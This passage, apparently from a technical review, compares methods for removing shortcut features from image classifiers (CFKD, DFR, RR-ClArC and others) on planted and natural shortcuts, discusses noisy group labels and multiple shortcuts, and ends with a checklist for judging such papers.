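Each result comes from a single starting network, so the table doesn't measure chance variation. An earlier paper, published in 2025 by Bender and colleagues, including Delzer, gives a rough idea of it for the four symmetric sets and Follicles. CFKD's five scores are identical in both papers, so they appear to be the same measurements rather than a replication. Between the papers, DFR's score fell from 71.9% to 63.2% on symmetric Camelyon17 and rose from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles. The uncorrected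 score on Follicles also rose, from 65.9% to 72.5%, which reduces CFKD's gain there from 18.0 points to 11.4.

Only two of CFKD's six wins, by 14.9 points on symmetric Squares and 10.9 on symmetric Smiling, are clearly larger than the nine points by which a new run or a small change in procedure might move a score. Its 1.2-point lead on Follicles could come from one or two photographs. Only 24 small growing follicles remained outside the training set, so the result on one such test image moves the average by at least a point.

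Bender helped develop CFKD, so a test by an unrelated team would be useful, but that involvement doesn't justify dismissing the result. On the four asymmetric sets, which were new in 2026, CFKD ranked first on two and a close second on one, and failed on the other.

The ranking may also depend on the network. Bender and colleagues repeated the symmetric Camelyon17 test with UNI, a large network pretrained on pathology images. CFKD had improved the small network by 23.4 points but improved a fine-tuned UNI by only 2.7, and its lead over DFR shrank from 6.8 points to 2.3. They also found that DFR and RR-ClArC improved faster than CFKD as the number of training images grew, although CFKD stayed ahead.

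### Group labels from heatmap clusters

Few developers have the true group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, the heatmap clustering method. They obtained usable labels for five of the nine sets. Their text lists symmetric Smiling among the failures, but their table includes results for it. The labels were nearly perfect only for Squares. On symmetric Smiling, the clustering put 30 images into a rare group that should have had 10, and only 20% of the 30 belonged there.

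Even these labels required expert help, because automatic clustering almost never worked. The researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, and they knew which trigger they were looking for. In some plots, other features stood out more than the trigger. Camelyon17 images grouped by a black bar along the edge, and celebrity photographs grouped by background colour.

| Data set | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, cluster labels | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, cluster labels |
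|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 78.6% | 76.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 85.2% | 76.2% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 65.9% | 64.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 81.5% | 76.5% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% | 78.3% |

These are average group accuracies. RR-ClArC lost more than ten points on two sets and ended below the uncorrected network on Follicles. P-ClArC always stayed above the uncorrected network. CFKD does not use the labels, so its results did not change. RR-ClArC gained seven points on symmetric Squares, where the labels were almost the same, which is another sign of noisy selection.

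Wrong labels can harm a correction during training or when the researcher chooses between settings. On Smiling, the harm probably came from the choice of settings. One of RR-ClArC's 20 highest-ranked settings would have done about as well as the method did with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led to a different choice. A researcher who can check only a few labels by hand should therefore start with the validation images.

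### From planted triggers to natural shortcuts

Planted triggers give researchers known labels, matched pairs of images and an adjustable p, which natural shortcuts rarely allow. For example, researchers can't photograph the same face with only the gender changed.

A pasted mark is also unusually convenient because it is either present or absent, looks much the same every time and is unrelated to the rest of the picture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that arise when people collect data from those that exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water. Pasted marks imitate the first kind. In the second kind, the shortcut and the core feature may share a cause, as follicle size and cell layers do, and a correction can then hardly remove one without affecting the other.

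Delzer and Bender's results suggest that the size of an improvement does not carry over from one dataset to another. CFKD removed 89% of the remaining error on symmetric Squares but only 23% on symmetric Blond, where gender is the shortcut, while RR-ClArC removed 58% and 7%. The ranking of the methods was more consistent, though not reliably so. It was almost the same on Blond as on Squares, but DFR moved from last place on Squares to second on Follicles.

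Müller and colleagues also compared four methods, first on thick and thin digits and then on chest X-rays in which the patient's sex agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The next table shows how much of the drop each method recovered on X-ray test images with the correlation reversed.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on mutual information | 79% | 80% |
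| Adversarial classifier | 55% | 41% |
| Repeating images from rare groups | 48% | 65% |
| Penalty on distance correlation | 41% | 14% |

The best and worst methods stayed the same, but simply repeating rare images overtook the adversarial classifier. The digit figures use accuracy and the X-ray figures use area under the curve, so the methods' ranking is more meaningful than the exact percentages.

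Natural biases may also be weaker and rarer than those in benchmarks. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a feature shifts class proportions, and what share of a data set has any feature that shifts them substantially. That share was 100% in the usual benchmarks, but 8% in COCO (a photo collection in which skateboards mostly appear with men) and 15% in COMPAS (a table of criminal-risk records). Two data sets, one of them without images, are weak evidence about natural bias in general.

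They tested Learning from Failure, which, like Just Train Twice, gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. On Colored MNIST with a strong colour bias in every class, it raised accuracy on images that contradict the bias from 48.5% to 65.6%. When the bias was strong but rare, it lowered this accuracy from 85.2% to 58.0%. On unbiased data, average accuracy fell from 94.1% to 70.2%.

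Kuang and colleagues attribute the damage to images without any biased feature. The biased network learns to classify these correctly too, so they receive little weight and the final network learns much less from them than it could. Shuffling patches of each image while training the biased network prevents it from learning shapes. With this change, accuracy on the strong but rare bias rose to 90.6%.

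Contaminating a single class creates this kind of strong but rare bias. For example, a patch on 25% of CIFAR-10's airplanes predicts the class perfectly but appears in only 2.5% of all images. In this respect, such a data set resembles natural bias more closely than most benchmarks do, and a method that performs best on those benchmarks may still fail on it.

Pairs of images that are identical except for the trigger can also make a correction look easier than it would be in practice. Alavi corrected networks by training them on edited images in which the shortcut no longer matched the label. On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy reached 93.5% with exact edits and 80.0% with edits made by a generative model, compared with 74.1% without correction. Depending on the data set, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the background to the other type.

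Success on one natural shortcut does not guarantee success on other data either. In the same study, Zheng and colleagues' method, ShortcutProbe, raised worst group accuracy from 44.8% to 82.4% on blond hair. On Spawrious, a benchmark with misleading backgrounds, worst group accuracy stayed at 55.1% on one version and fell from 34.1% to 32.7% on the other. Testing on both planted and natural shortcuts is therefore safer. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) does this by combining planted marks in digits and skin images with natural skin patches and backgrounds from ImageNet.

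### When there is more than one shortcut

Real data sets often contain several shortcuts, and removing one can increase errors from another. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi explains it with a linear model in which every feature has a strength. In this model, the network classifies an image correctly if the core feature and the shortcuts that agree with the label have a greater total strength than the shortcuts that disagree.

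In an invented example, the core feature has a strength of 1.5, and a background and a watermark have strengths of 2 each. If only the watermark disagrees with the label, the total is 1.5 + 2 − 2 = 1.5, and the answer is right. Removing the background shortcut leaves 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the answer becomes wrong because the background no longer offsets the watermark. When both disagree with the label, the total improves from −2.5 to −0.5. In this model, a correction can harm particular groups but never lowers worst group accuracy over all combinations.

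Alavi found the same pattern in the bird photographs with a watermark, averaged over five networks.

| Shortcuts removed | Only the watermark disagrees | Only the background disagrees | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

The losses were small here because the pretrained network recognised the birds well. In a network trained from scratch on images of cats and dogs with four planted triggers, removing one trigger lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points in the groups where the model predicts harm.

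Testing mitigation methods on a single shortcut can give misleading results. UrbanCars, a benchmark of city and country cars, has two shortcuts: a misleading background and a misleading object nearby. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that its correction beat the best competitor by 1.4 points on BAR, a benchmark with one shortcut, and by 19.9 points on UrbanCars. Every method that asked a language model to name the shortcut did worse on UrbanCars than no correction at all. It also helps to score each shortcut separately, since a correction may not remove them equally well. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that its correction removed the influence of the background slightly more completely than that of the object.

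### A checklist for reading a paper's claim

1. Find the evidence that the uncorrected network relied on the trigger and that a clean network did not.
2. Check whether the researchers changed any labels. If they did, the result concerns a backdoor.
3. Work out p, q and the number of triggered images. If q is zero, ask how a method that needs every group could run at all.
4. Check that all methods started from the same network, and that an uncorrected network received the same extra training.
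5. List what each method knew, including the labels behind its choice of settings and the data behind any teacher network.
6. Count the validation images in the smallest group. With fewer than ten, each image moves that group's accuracy by more than ten points.
7. Count the starting networks, and disregard any lead smaller than the spread between them.
8. Read clean accuracy, triggered accuracy and worst group accuracy together, and calculate the break-even share.
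9. Look for a random or placebo correction that did nearly as well.
10. See whether the researchers tested for other shortcuts after the correction.
11. Look for a test on a natural shortcut, and for one by people who did not develop the method.
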